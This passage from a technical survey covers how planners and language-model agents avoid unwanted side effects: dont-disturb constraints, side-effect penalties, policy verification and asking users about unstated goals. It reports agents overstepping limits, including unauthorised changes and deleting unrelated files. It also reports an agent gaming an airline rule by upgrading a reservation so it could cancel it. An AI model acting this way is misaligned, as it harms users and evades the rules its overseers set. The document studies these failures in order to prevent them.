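Both definitions refer back to the initial state, so the agent doesn't have to repair what was already wrong. In one of Weld and Etzioni's examples, the constraint is that nobody else can read a certain user's files. If one file is readable at the start, the agent may leave it that way, but it must not make any others readable. Referring back to the initial state also keeps dont-disturb constraints from contradicting each other, because in a static world an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

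*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies the stricter requirement that a given formula be false throughout the plan. If the formula is true at the start, no plan qualifies, not even one that would make it false immediately. The paper also shows how a planner can learn during its search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition.

The difference in priority matters when the agent can't satisfy both the goal and the constraint. Suppose the user of the disk agent asks for low disk use and adds dont-disturb(present(f)), so that no file may disappear. No plan can do both, as the earlier certificate showed, so the planner refuses. With restore(present(f)) instead, the agent deletes a file, because Weld and Etzioni's procedure abandons whatever it cannot restore. No plan for low disk use satisfies this constraint either, since it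 allows a file to be missing at the end only if the goal itself implies that the file is gone.

### Testing an action before adding it

The planner checks dont-disturb constraints while it builds the plan, much as a partial-order planner checks for threats to causal links. Before it adds an action, it compares each effect with each constraint and works out under what condition the effect would violate it. Take the constraint that no file may lose its last copy:

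dont-disturb(present(f) ∨ backup(f)).

The action delete(paper) makes present(paper) false, so it violates the constraint if backup(paper) is false too. For an action with e effects and a constraint with c literals (fluents or negated fluents), the test takes O(ec) time. Here it needs at most four comparisons, and the time doesn't grow with the number of states.

If the test finds a possible violation, the planner has four responses:

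| Response | When it is possible | What the planner does | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true in the initial state | Adds the action unchanged | Linear in the size of the initial state |
| Confront | The action has this effect only if some condition S holds | Adds the action, and a subgoal that S is false when it runs | Linear in the size of S |
| Evade | Something else can keep the constraint true | Adds the action, and a subgoal that secures this | The time to work out what must hold before the action |
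| Refuse | Always | Looks for a different action | Constant |

The planner can't disavow delete(paper), because the paper is on the disk at the start. It can't confront the action either, because the deletion is unconditional. (If the tool also erased a file's backup whenever synchronisation was on, the planner could confront that effect by switching synchronisation off first.) But it can evade the violation by putting archive(paper) before delete(paper), so that a backup exists. The agent can't back up the cache, so the planner must refuse delete(cache). Of the seven valid plans with at most two steps, only the plan archive(paper), delete(paper) remains.

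The rule for disavowing is too lenient if taken literally. Suppose a third file, notes, is on tape but not on the disk, and the agent can copy files back from tape and erase tapes. It copies notes to the disk, erases the tape, and then deletes notes from the disk. Erasing the tape passes the test because the disk still holds a copy. The planner can disavow the final deletion because notes was not on the disk at the start. No copy of the file remains, although it satisfied the constraint at the start. The planner should disavow an effect only if the constraint itself was false for that file at the start, which is the condition Weld and Etzioni use for restore constraints.

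They point out a different limit themselves. A planner often adds an action such as delete(f) before it has decided which file f is. The test may then be too strict, so the planner can lose completeness by missing a safe plan that exists. By their account, the plans it does find are still sound and safe. They believe restoring completeness would make the test take exponential time in the worst case. Ruling out actions can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever.

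### Too broad or too narrow

The constraint on all files protects the paper, but it is too broad for a user whose cache is disposable, because it rules out the one-step plan delete(cache). If the tape drive is broken, the planner finds no plan for the request, although deleting the cache would do no harm. A real disk may hold thousands of temporary files that nobody wants to back up.

If the user applies the same constraint to the paper alone, four plans remain:

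- delete(cache)
- delete(cache), archive(paper)
- archive(paper), delete(cache)
- archive(paper), delete(paper)

An optimal planner now returns delete(cache), which suits the writer from the two-user example. The developer loses the cache in three of the four plans. The constraint also does not protect a new file that someone saves to the disk next week.

A compromise is to cover all files except those marked as temporary. But someone has to mark them, and the developer and the writer would mark the cache differently.

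A constraint that is too broad is easier to notice than one that is too narrow, because the planner refuses or takes a detour, and the user can then relax the constraint. With a constraint that is too narrow, the goal is still misaligned, and the user may find out only after losing a file. Starting with broad constraints seems better when a loss would be irreversible, though users who see too many refusals may turn the constraints off.

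A modeller can also build the protection into the actions. Adding backup(paper) to the preconditions of delete(paper) leaves the same four plans as the constraint on the paper. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of repair. The user describes the state that must never occur, and the program gives it to a planner as a goal. If the planner finds a plan, the program changes one of the actions in it and tries again, until no plan exists. One version of the search finds the smallest possible number of changes.

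The smallest repair is not always the best one. Adding a single precondition that can never be true would protect the paper, but only by making it impossible to delete at all. Their program may also remove an effect from an action, which makes sense if the actions are steps in an approval workflow that the user can redesign. For actions on the disk, removing an effect would only make the action model wrong.

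### Cleaning up afterwards

Restore constraints are for temporary disturbances. With restore(compressed(f)), an agent that unpacks old mail files to search them must compress them again afterwards.

Weld and Etzioni's planner handles such constraints in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then adds a clean-up goal for every restore constraint that an action in the plan violates, and tries to extend the plan to achieve these goals. The extra actions can make a new mess, as when someone wipes crumbs off a counter onto a clean floor, so the planner has to test them too. If it can't achieve a clean-up goal, it drops it.

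This procedure can fail to leave things tidy even when a tidy plan exists. Suppose the user adds restore(present(paper)), and the first phase chooses delete(paper). The second phase searches for a way to bring the paper back and fails. Deleting the cache would have achieved the goal with the paper still in place, but the planner never revisits its choice from the first phase. Revisiting it could require searching through every way of achieving the goal.

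The problem did not come up in the cases Weld and Etzioni investigated. They say this is partly because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, though deleting a file without a backup is not.

### Avoiding changes that nobody listed

A user can write a constraint only for something they have thought of. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that doesn't require listing every forbidden change. It defines a side effect as any change to the state that the goal doesn't require. A plan has a fluent side effect if a fluent that was true at the start is false at the end, or if a fluent outside the goal that was false at the start is true at the end. A fluent-preserving plan has as few of these as possible.

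An ordinary planner that minimises cost can find such a plan after a compilation, a mechanical translation into a new planning problem. For the disk it works like this:

1. The original actions cost nothing, and a new action, end, becomes applicable once low-disk is true. After end, the original actions are no longer available.
2. The planner must then record whether each of the other three fluents has changed. Recording "unchanged" is free and recording "changed" costs 1, and in each case only the correct record is applicable.
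3. The new goal is that end has happened and that all three records exist.

A plan's cost in the new problem is therefore its number of side effects. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* proves that the lowest-cost plans in the new problem correspond exactly to the plans with the fewest side effects in the old one.

On the disk, however, this criterion ranks deleting the only copy of the paper above archiving it first. Both delete(paper) and delete(cache) have one side effect, while archive(paper), delete(paper) has two, because making a backup is also a change. A modeller could weight the fluents differently, but would then have to decide in advance which changes matter.

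Klassen and colleagues mainly propose checking what a plan prevents others from doing. A plan has a goal side effect if it leaves another agent unable to achieve a goal that the agent could have achieved before the plan ran. Suppose the writer will want the paper on the disk and can copy it back from tape, while the developer will want the cache. Then delete(paper) blocks the writer and delete(cache) blocks the developer, but the plan archive(paper), delete(paper) blocks neither. This is the same plan that the broad dont-disturb constraint left, and here nobody had to specify that files need backups.

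Someone has to list the goals that others might have and weight them by importance or probability. If the list leaves out the developer's goals, delete(cache) also has no goal side effects.

The writer may also have a fixed routine, such as a script that prints the paper from the disk every morning. The plan archive(paper), delete(paper) breaks the script even though the writer could still get the paper back. Klassen and colleagues call this a policy side effect, and give separate compilations for minimising each kind. To find a plan with the fewest goal side effects, the planner saves a copy of the final state, lets each of the other agents try to reach its goal from there, and incurs a penalty for each goal it gives up.

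They tested the compilations on adapted competition domains and on a small world of their own. In their own world, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it crosses, which animals then can't enter. The direct route cuts a beaver off from a tree and from some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells, and a plan that minimises goal side effects uses this ability to reopen the way to two of the three. Adding up the results for ten problems gives these totals (two further problems were copies of one of the ten with irrelevant objects added):

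| Kind of plan | Changed fluents | Broken policies | Blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard planning | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fewest changed fluents | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Fewest broken policies | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Fewest blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Minimising changes helped others only a little, and in one problem it blocked a goal that the standard plan had left open. Six blocked goals, half of them in the truck's world, are too few to show how much the method would help elsewhere. Planning for the fewest blocked goals also took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, compared with about half a second for standard planning. Klassen and colleagues add that their method considers only what others can do immediately after the plan, not while it is running. They also note that a planner without a fluent for a broken vase can't avoid breaking one.

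Hand-written action models often lack such fluents. Models learned from data may describe many more effects than a modeller would write down, and a goal that mentions only a few of them leaves the planner free to change the rest. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that incomplete objectives may therefore become a more important problem for planners.

### Earlier penalties in reinforcement learning

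Klassen and colleagues drew on earlier work in reinforcement learning that tried to discourage side effects by adding a penalty to the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, compare the difficulty to the frame problem, since a designer can't list everything an agent should leave alone. A common approach was to reward the agent for being able to return to its starting state, but this fails when the task is irreversible. If an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, it can't return to its starting state, so the reward gives it no reason to avoid further irreversible damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

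Krakovna and colleagues instead reward the agent for remaining able to carry out other tasks later. In its simple form, this gives the agent a reason to take food from a person who is eating it, so that the food remains available for later tasks. They avoid this by counting only tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. A related method, attainable utility preservation, penalises any change, compared with doing nothing, in how well the agent could pursue a set of other objectives. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) shows why keeping options open can be right for an agent that will learn its true objective only later. Such an agent should balance the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue whatever objective it learns.

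### Checking plans against written policies

Agents based on language models now do office and programming work, where an agent can complete its task and still change things it should have left alone. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, calls it "harmful success" when an agent completes a harmless task but causes unintended damage, such as deleting unrelated files. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers 11 leading models and 201 office tasks, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

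Many workplaces already have written policies on what employees must not do. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks a language model's plan against such policies before the agent acts. A language model first translates the written policy into logical formulas, and people correct the result. One airline rule becomes a formula that requires the agent, before cancelling any reservation, to check that the passenger on that reservation has not yet flown.

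For each request, the model then writes a plan with branches, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it; otherwise decline". A program verifier called Dafny tries to prove three things about the plan:

- Every call to a tool meets the tool's preconditions.
- The plan cannot get stuck before it reaches an end.
- Every path through the plan obeys every formula.

If a proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. Like the soundness proofs for classical planners, these proofs assume that the tool descriptions are accurate. A second program checks each call during execution and blocks any that would break a rule, because some plans never pass verification and the agent may not follow those that do.

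He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks: 50 from an airline, 114 from a shop and 43 that involve files and documents. With SOTERIA, every run conformed to the policies. Among the baselines, which included three other kinds of guardrail, the highest conformance for any model on any set of tasks was 93%. Conformance does not mean that the agent completed the task, which He and colleagues scored separately. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, with the best baseline for each model in brackets:

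| Model | Airline | Shop | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 (50.0) | 35.1 (20.2) | 11.6 (2.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 (36.0) | 45.6 (38.6) | 16.3 (2.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 (30.0) | 56.1 (31.6) | 9.3 (4.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 (56.0) | 90.4 (46.5) | 18.6 (11.6) |

Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the airline and shop tasks. On the 43 file and document tasks, it reached 100% conformance with guardrails but completed only 8. Without guardrails it completed 13, though it broke a rule in 8 of these. An agent can conform perfectly, and satisfy every dont-disturb constraint, by doing nothing. He et al. conclude that safety and usefulness need not be traded off. Their airline and shop results support this, but on the file tasks Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both completed more without guardrails.

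Most of the results come from a single attempt at each task, but He and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4-mini five times on the airline tasks, with three planning retries instead of eight. It completed 50.8% of them on average, compared with 48.0% for the best baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. Conformance was 100% in all five runs.

On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini conformed in 80% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 58% when the system verified plans but did not block calls. Blocking calls raised both to 100%, which is expected because the blocker and the scorer use the same formulas. The score therefore can't reveal an error in the formulas, and He and colleagues report that they corrected some and added others while auditing the results.

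One of their examples shows how a formula can be too narrow. Without guardrails, an agent that had to cancel a reservation first upgraded it to business class, because the airline allows business passengers to cancel. It didn't check whether any flights had already been flown, yet the benchmark gave it full marks because the reservation ended up cancelled. SOTERIA would have blocked the cancellation because of the missing check. But neither of the two formulas about cancellation covers how the reservation came to be in business class. If the agent had made the check and looked up the reservation again after upgrading it, it would have satisfied both formulas, although He and colleagues say the policy does not permit this workaround.

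## Can a planner find out what the user left unsaid?

The developer who needs the cache and the writer who needs the paper both ask only for low disk use. A planner that knows nothing else about them can't serve both. A single question could tell them apart, but the agent has to work out which question to ask.

### Why "is that all you want?" fails

A planner could ask the user whether low disk use is all they want, but Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that this question is bound to fail, because users omit conditions for reasons other than forgetting. Suppose the user believes that the agent will compress the paper to save space. This user sees no risk to any file, so they honestly answer that low disk use is enough. The agent has no compression tool, so it deletes the paper.

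Questions about single fluents work better. A user may not think to mention that the paper has to be on the disk afterwards, but can say whether it does when asked, even without knowing why the agent is asking. A large planning problem has too many fluents to ask about them all, though, so the agent needs a shorter list.

### From the user's plan to a list of questions

Mechergui and Sreedharan get this list from a plan. Besides the stated goal G, the user supplies a plan that they believe would work. The agent may be unable to carry it out, like the robot that can't climb a ladder to reach the good tea leaves. The agent also has the user's model, which describes the initial state as the user sees it and the actions that the user thinks the agent has. The algorithm then goes as follows:

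1. The agent checks whether it can achieve G at all. If it can't, it reports that no plan exists.
2. It simulates the user's plan in the user's model. Let S be the set of fluents that are true at the end. The user expects this outcome to be satisfactory, so S must contain the whole intended goal G\*.
3. It looks for a plan in its own model that achieves everything in S. If there is one, it returns that plan without asking anything.
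4. Otherwise it ranks the fluents in S that are not in G by the estimated value of asking about them, and asks about one at a time.
5. After a "yes", it adds the fluent to the goal. If it can't achieve the enlarged goal, it reports that no plan exists.
6. After a "no", it drops the fluent and looks for a plan that achieves everything left in S. If there is one, it returns that plan.
7. If it runs out of questions, it returns a plan for G and the fluents that the user confirmed.

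For the user who expects compression, the supplied plan is compress(paper), and S is { low-disk, present(paper), present(cache) }. The earlier certificate shows that the agent can't achieve all three, so it has to ask. The ranking treats the two files equally here, so suppose the agent starts with the cache:

| What the user wants besides low disk use | Must the cache stay? | Must the paper stay? | Result |
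|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | no | (no need to ask) | delete(cache) |
| The cache | yes | no | delete(paper) |
| Both files | yes | yes | No plan exists |

The writer and the developer now get different plans, and the user who wants both files learns that this is impossible.

The ranking depends partly on how likely the user is to care about a fluent f. If the user's plan is longer than the stated goal requires, the user probably had a reason for the extra steps. The agent therefore gives f a weight of

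e^(−β·|c − c_f|),

where c is the length of the user's plan, c_f is the length of the shortest plan in the user's model that achieves both G and f, and β describes how closely the user keeps to shortest plans. Suppose the plan with the ladder has six steps, and the user thinks that ordinary tea would take three. With β = 1, good leaves get a weight of 1, because they explain all six steps. Water gets e⁻³, or about 0.05, because the three-step plan uses water too. The ranking also takes into account how much an answer would settle about whether the agent can achieve the intended goal.

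Using the ladder gets the same high weight as the good leaves, because it explains the extra steps equally well. The robot finds a plan once the user says that the ladder doesn't matter. Over ten runs of the tea example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average and never more than eight.

### What the answers guarantee

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that the algorithm is complete, meaning that it finds a plan that achieves the intended goal, G\*, whenever one exists. At any point, G\* contains G and every fluent the user has confirmed, and none that the user has rejected. A plan that achieves G, the confirmed fluents and all those the agent has not asked about yet must therefore achieve G\*. If the agent can't achieve G and the confirmed fluents together, no plan achieves G\*. When no questions remain, G and the confirmed fluents are exactly G\*.

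The same argument shows that every plan the algorithm returns achieves the intended goal. Besides an accurate action model, the proof needs these premises:

- The agent knows the user's model.
- The user's plan achieves G\* in that model.
- The user's answers are true.
- G\* is a set of fluents that the user and the agent share.

The last premise is easy to violate. Suppose the user needs the cache on the disk and a copy of the paper on either the disk or tape. If the agent asks whether the cache must stay on the disk, the user says yes. If it asks whether the paper must stay there, the user truthfully says no, because a copy on tape would do. The agent may then delete the only copy, although archiving the paper first would have satisfied the user. Questions about single fluents don't reveal that the user's goal contains an "or". A modeller can add a fluent for "some copy exists", but only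 if they anticipate the need for it.

### How many questions it takes

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five problems from each of five competition domains. They used the original goal as the intended one and removed one random condition from it to get the stated goal. To get the user's model, they removed random preconditions and delete effects from the action model, so the simulated user tended to think that actions were easier and less disruptive than they were. They ran each problem ten times and compared the number of questions the agent asked with the most it could ask, which is the number of fluents in S outside G.

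| Domain | Problems with no questions | Questions asked on the others | Questions possible on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 26.0 | 29 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1 | 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 20.7 | 49 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 30.9 | 36 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 | 55 |
| Total | 13 of 25 | 121.0 | 192 |

The third column is the sum of the averages for each problem. Mechergui and Sreedharan report that the first Blocksworld problem took 6.4 of 7 possible questions on average, and the fourth Rover problem took 29.3 of 55.

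On 13 problems, the agent could achieve everything the user expected, including the condition missing from the stated goal, so it had nothing to ask. On the other 12, it asked 63% of the possible questions. Across all 25 problems, it avoided 477 of the possible questions, 406 of them on the first 13. Most of the reduction therefore comes from trying to achieve all of S first, rather than from asking the right questions early.

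The test was also easy. Each simulated user had left out only one condition and answered every question correctly, however many there were, whereas few real people would answer 29 questions before a robot starts work.

### Starting from a reward

Many people hope a planner will save them from writing a plan themselves. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan show how an agent can instead use a reward function to work out what to ask the user. They treat the reward as the user's attempt to make the agent visit some states and avoid others. They assume that, in the user's model, every optimal policy visits all the states the user wants and none that the user objects to.

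This gives the agent two lists. The "avoid" list contains the states that no optimal policy in the user's model visits, and the "visit" list contains those that every such policy visits. Both lists may include states the user doesn't care about, but they leave out nothing the user does care about. The agent then looks for a policy in its own model that satisfies both lists. If there is none, it asks the user about the states that cause the conflict, for example whether it has to avoid a certain room.

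The "avoid" list also covers outcomes that the user thought impossible. Suppose the user wrongly believes a door is locked. No policy in the user's model enters the room behind it, so the list includes the room even if the user never thought about that room. The agent will look for a route that avoids the room, and will ask about the room if it can't find one.

In tests on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 cells, the agent asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the type and size of the grid. The slowest set of problems took less than four minutes per problem. The agent's policies can't violate the user's expectations as long as the premises hold. Mechergui and Sreedharan compared the agent with a modified version of inverse reward design, which tries to infer the reward the designer intended. This version violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, but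 it couldn't ask questions, so the comparison favours the new method.

### Asking for permission

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, propose that an agent should change only those features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. In effect, every other feature is under a don't-disturb constraint until the user lifts it, so the agent needs no model of what the user believes.

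In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building with doors, boxes and a carpet. Without asking the user anything, it takes the best route that has no side effects. If it can ask one question, it chooses the one that minimises its maximum regret, which is the most its route could fall short of the best route the user would have allowed.

Suppose the route without side effects takes ten minutes, crossing the carpet takes four, and moving a box out of the way takes six. If the robot asks about the carpet and the user says no, it takes the ten-minute route even though the user might have let it move the box, so it loses at most four minutes. If it asks about the box and the user says no, it may lose six minutes, because the user might have let it cross the carpet. It should therefore ask about the carpet.

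In a shorter paper, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Zhang and colleagues report that their method is much faster than a more exhaustive search and chooses better questions than the best known heuristic. But when Mechergui and Sreedharan ran it on their grid worlds with no permissions given in advance, it solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. It spent most of that time computing candidate policies, whose number grows exponentially.

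In the disk example, every plan has a side effect, because the agent has to delete either the cache or the paper. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes an agent that asks the user about side effects until it finds a safe policy or proves that there is none, and tries to ask about as few as possible. The disk agent could ask whether it may delete the cache, and ask about the paper only if the answer is no. In the paper's experiments, the questions were nearly optimal and took much less computation to choose than with a method that guarantees the optimum.

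### Changing the surroundings

A designer can also reduce the need for questions by changing the environment. In the main example in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, somebody asks a robot to water greenhouse plants under heat lamps. The person expects it to use a watering pail and doesn't know that it can use a hose. The robot takes the hose, splashes the hot lamps and starts a fire. A designer who foresaw this could remove the hose or cover the lamps.

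The method measures divergence by counting the fluents that differ between the expected and the actual final state. Nobody knows in advance which plan the person has in mind, so the method computes the smallest and largest possible divergence over all pairs of plans. To find each one, a planner solves a combined problem in which it completes a plan in the person's model, then one in the robot's, and compares the two final states fluent by fluent. A high penalty for each agreement yields the largest divergence, and a penalty for each disagreement yields the smallest. The method then searches for a design by trying one change to the initial state, then two, and so on, until the smallest divergence is zero and the largest is within a chosen limit.

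A limit of zero would guarantee that the robot always produces the state the person expects, but it is very strict. Even if the person and the robot have identical models, the largest divergence is zero only if every plan for the goal ends in the same state. When the paper on the disk is write-protected, the agent may still either back it up or not, so the largest divergence is 1, although neither outcome harms anyone.

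The experiments set the limit to zero and used problems in which every plan for the goal ends in the same state. The person's model differed from the robot's only by five missing fluents in the initial state. These conditions guaranteed that a suitable set of five changes existed. Average search times ranged from 4 to 118 seconds, compared with 18 to 454 seconds for trying designs one by one. No people took part, so the experiments show only that the computation is feasible.

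### How people answer

Simulated users can make it look easier than it is to get missing facts by asking. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people played the user in 79 sessions with a language-model agent that planned routes, schedules and staffing. Each participant had notes containing facts that were not in the agent's records, such as that a vehicle had to be back by 10:00. They answered the agent's questions and accepted or rejected its plans.

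After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. When a language model simulated the user with an ordinary prompt, 7% of its replies did this. The agent still recovered from most of its mistakes, and its final plan was infeasible in 7.6% of the sessions with people and 6.1% of the runs with the simulated user.

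Tang and colleagues then adjusted the simulated user to reply more like the participants, and tested four language models on 43 tasks. They used a solver to find which missing facts mattered. In a candy-blending task, for example, the recorded prices of maltose and glucose syrup were outdated. Both new prices reduce the best possible profit, but only the maltose price changes which blend is best, so asking about the glucose syrup price is useless.

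The models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar facts that made no difference. On 58% of the tasks, the first plan from GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four models, was impossible to carry out. An agent with an explicit planner should be able to choose better questions, because it can compute whether an answer would change its plan.

The study provides limited evidence about intended goals. Only about a third of the hidden facts added a constraint or changed the objective, while the rest corrected the description of the world. Participants also read the facts from their notes, so the study doesn't show whether people recognise a condition they have always taken for granted when an agent asks about it. It also doesn't test the question "is that all you want?", because its rules limited participants to answering questions about specific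 objects.

### Does the unproved premise only move?

One could object that these methods just replace one unproved premise with another. Instead of assuming that the stated goal is complete, we now have to assume the following:

| Method | What has to be true instead |
|---|---|
| Goal alignment | The agent knows the user's model, the user's plan achieves the intended goal in it, and the answers are true |
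| Expectation alignment | The agent knows the user's model, the reward works in it, and the answers are true |
| Asking for permission | The features cover everything the user cares about, and the user grants only permissions they really mean |
| Environment design | The designer knows the person's model |

If the new premise is false, the user can still lose the paper. Suppose the agent's version of the user's model wrongly includes removal from the disk as an effect of compressing the paper. The simulated outcome S is then { low-disk, present(cache) }. The agent can achieve this by deleting the paper, so it deletes it without asking the user.

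The new premises can be an improvement if they are easier to check, although the objection is correct that some premise about the user always remains unproved. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* notes that a model of the user's beliefs, once learned, can serve for many tasks, and that several people may share one. Testing such a model is therefore useful more often than testing a stated goal, which is new with every request.

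An agent can also find errors in the model it attributes to the user before any harm is done. If the user proposes compress(paper) and that model contains no such action, the agent can discover that the model is wrong by simulating the plan. The agent cannot detect a condition missing from a stated goal this way.

The goal-alignment algorithm also tolerates many errors in the user's model. Its proof uses the model only to obtain S, and requires only that S contain the intended goal. If S contains too much, the agent may ask unnecessary questions, but it still finds a suitable plan. An agent that can't decide between two versions of the user's model can therefore simulate the plan in both and combine the results. In the extreme case, S contains every condition the fluents can express, and the agent needs neither the user's plan nor the user's model, but it may have to ask about nearly everything.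 The user's model therefore serves mainly to reduce the number of questions. Environment design doesn't tolerate errors in this way, because it doesn't involve asking the user questions.

The premises about the fluents and the answers are harder to check. If the model has no fluent for who can read the backup tapes, the agent can't ask about it. A user who wrongly believes that the cache rebuilds itself overnight will say that the agent may delete it.
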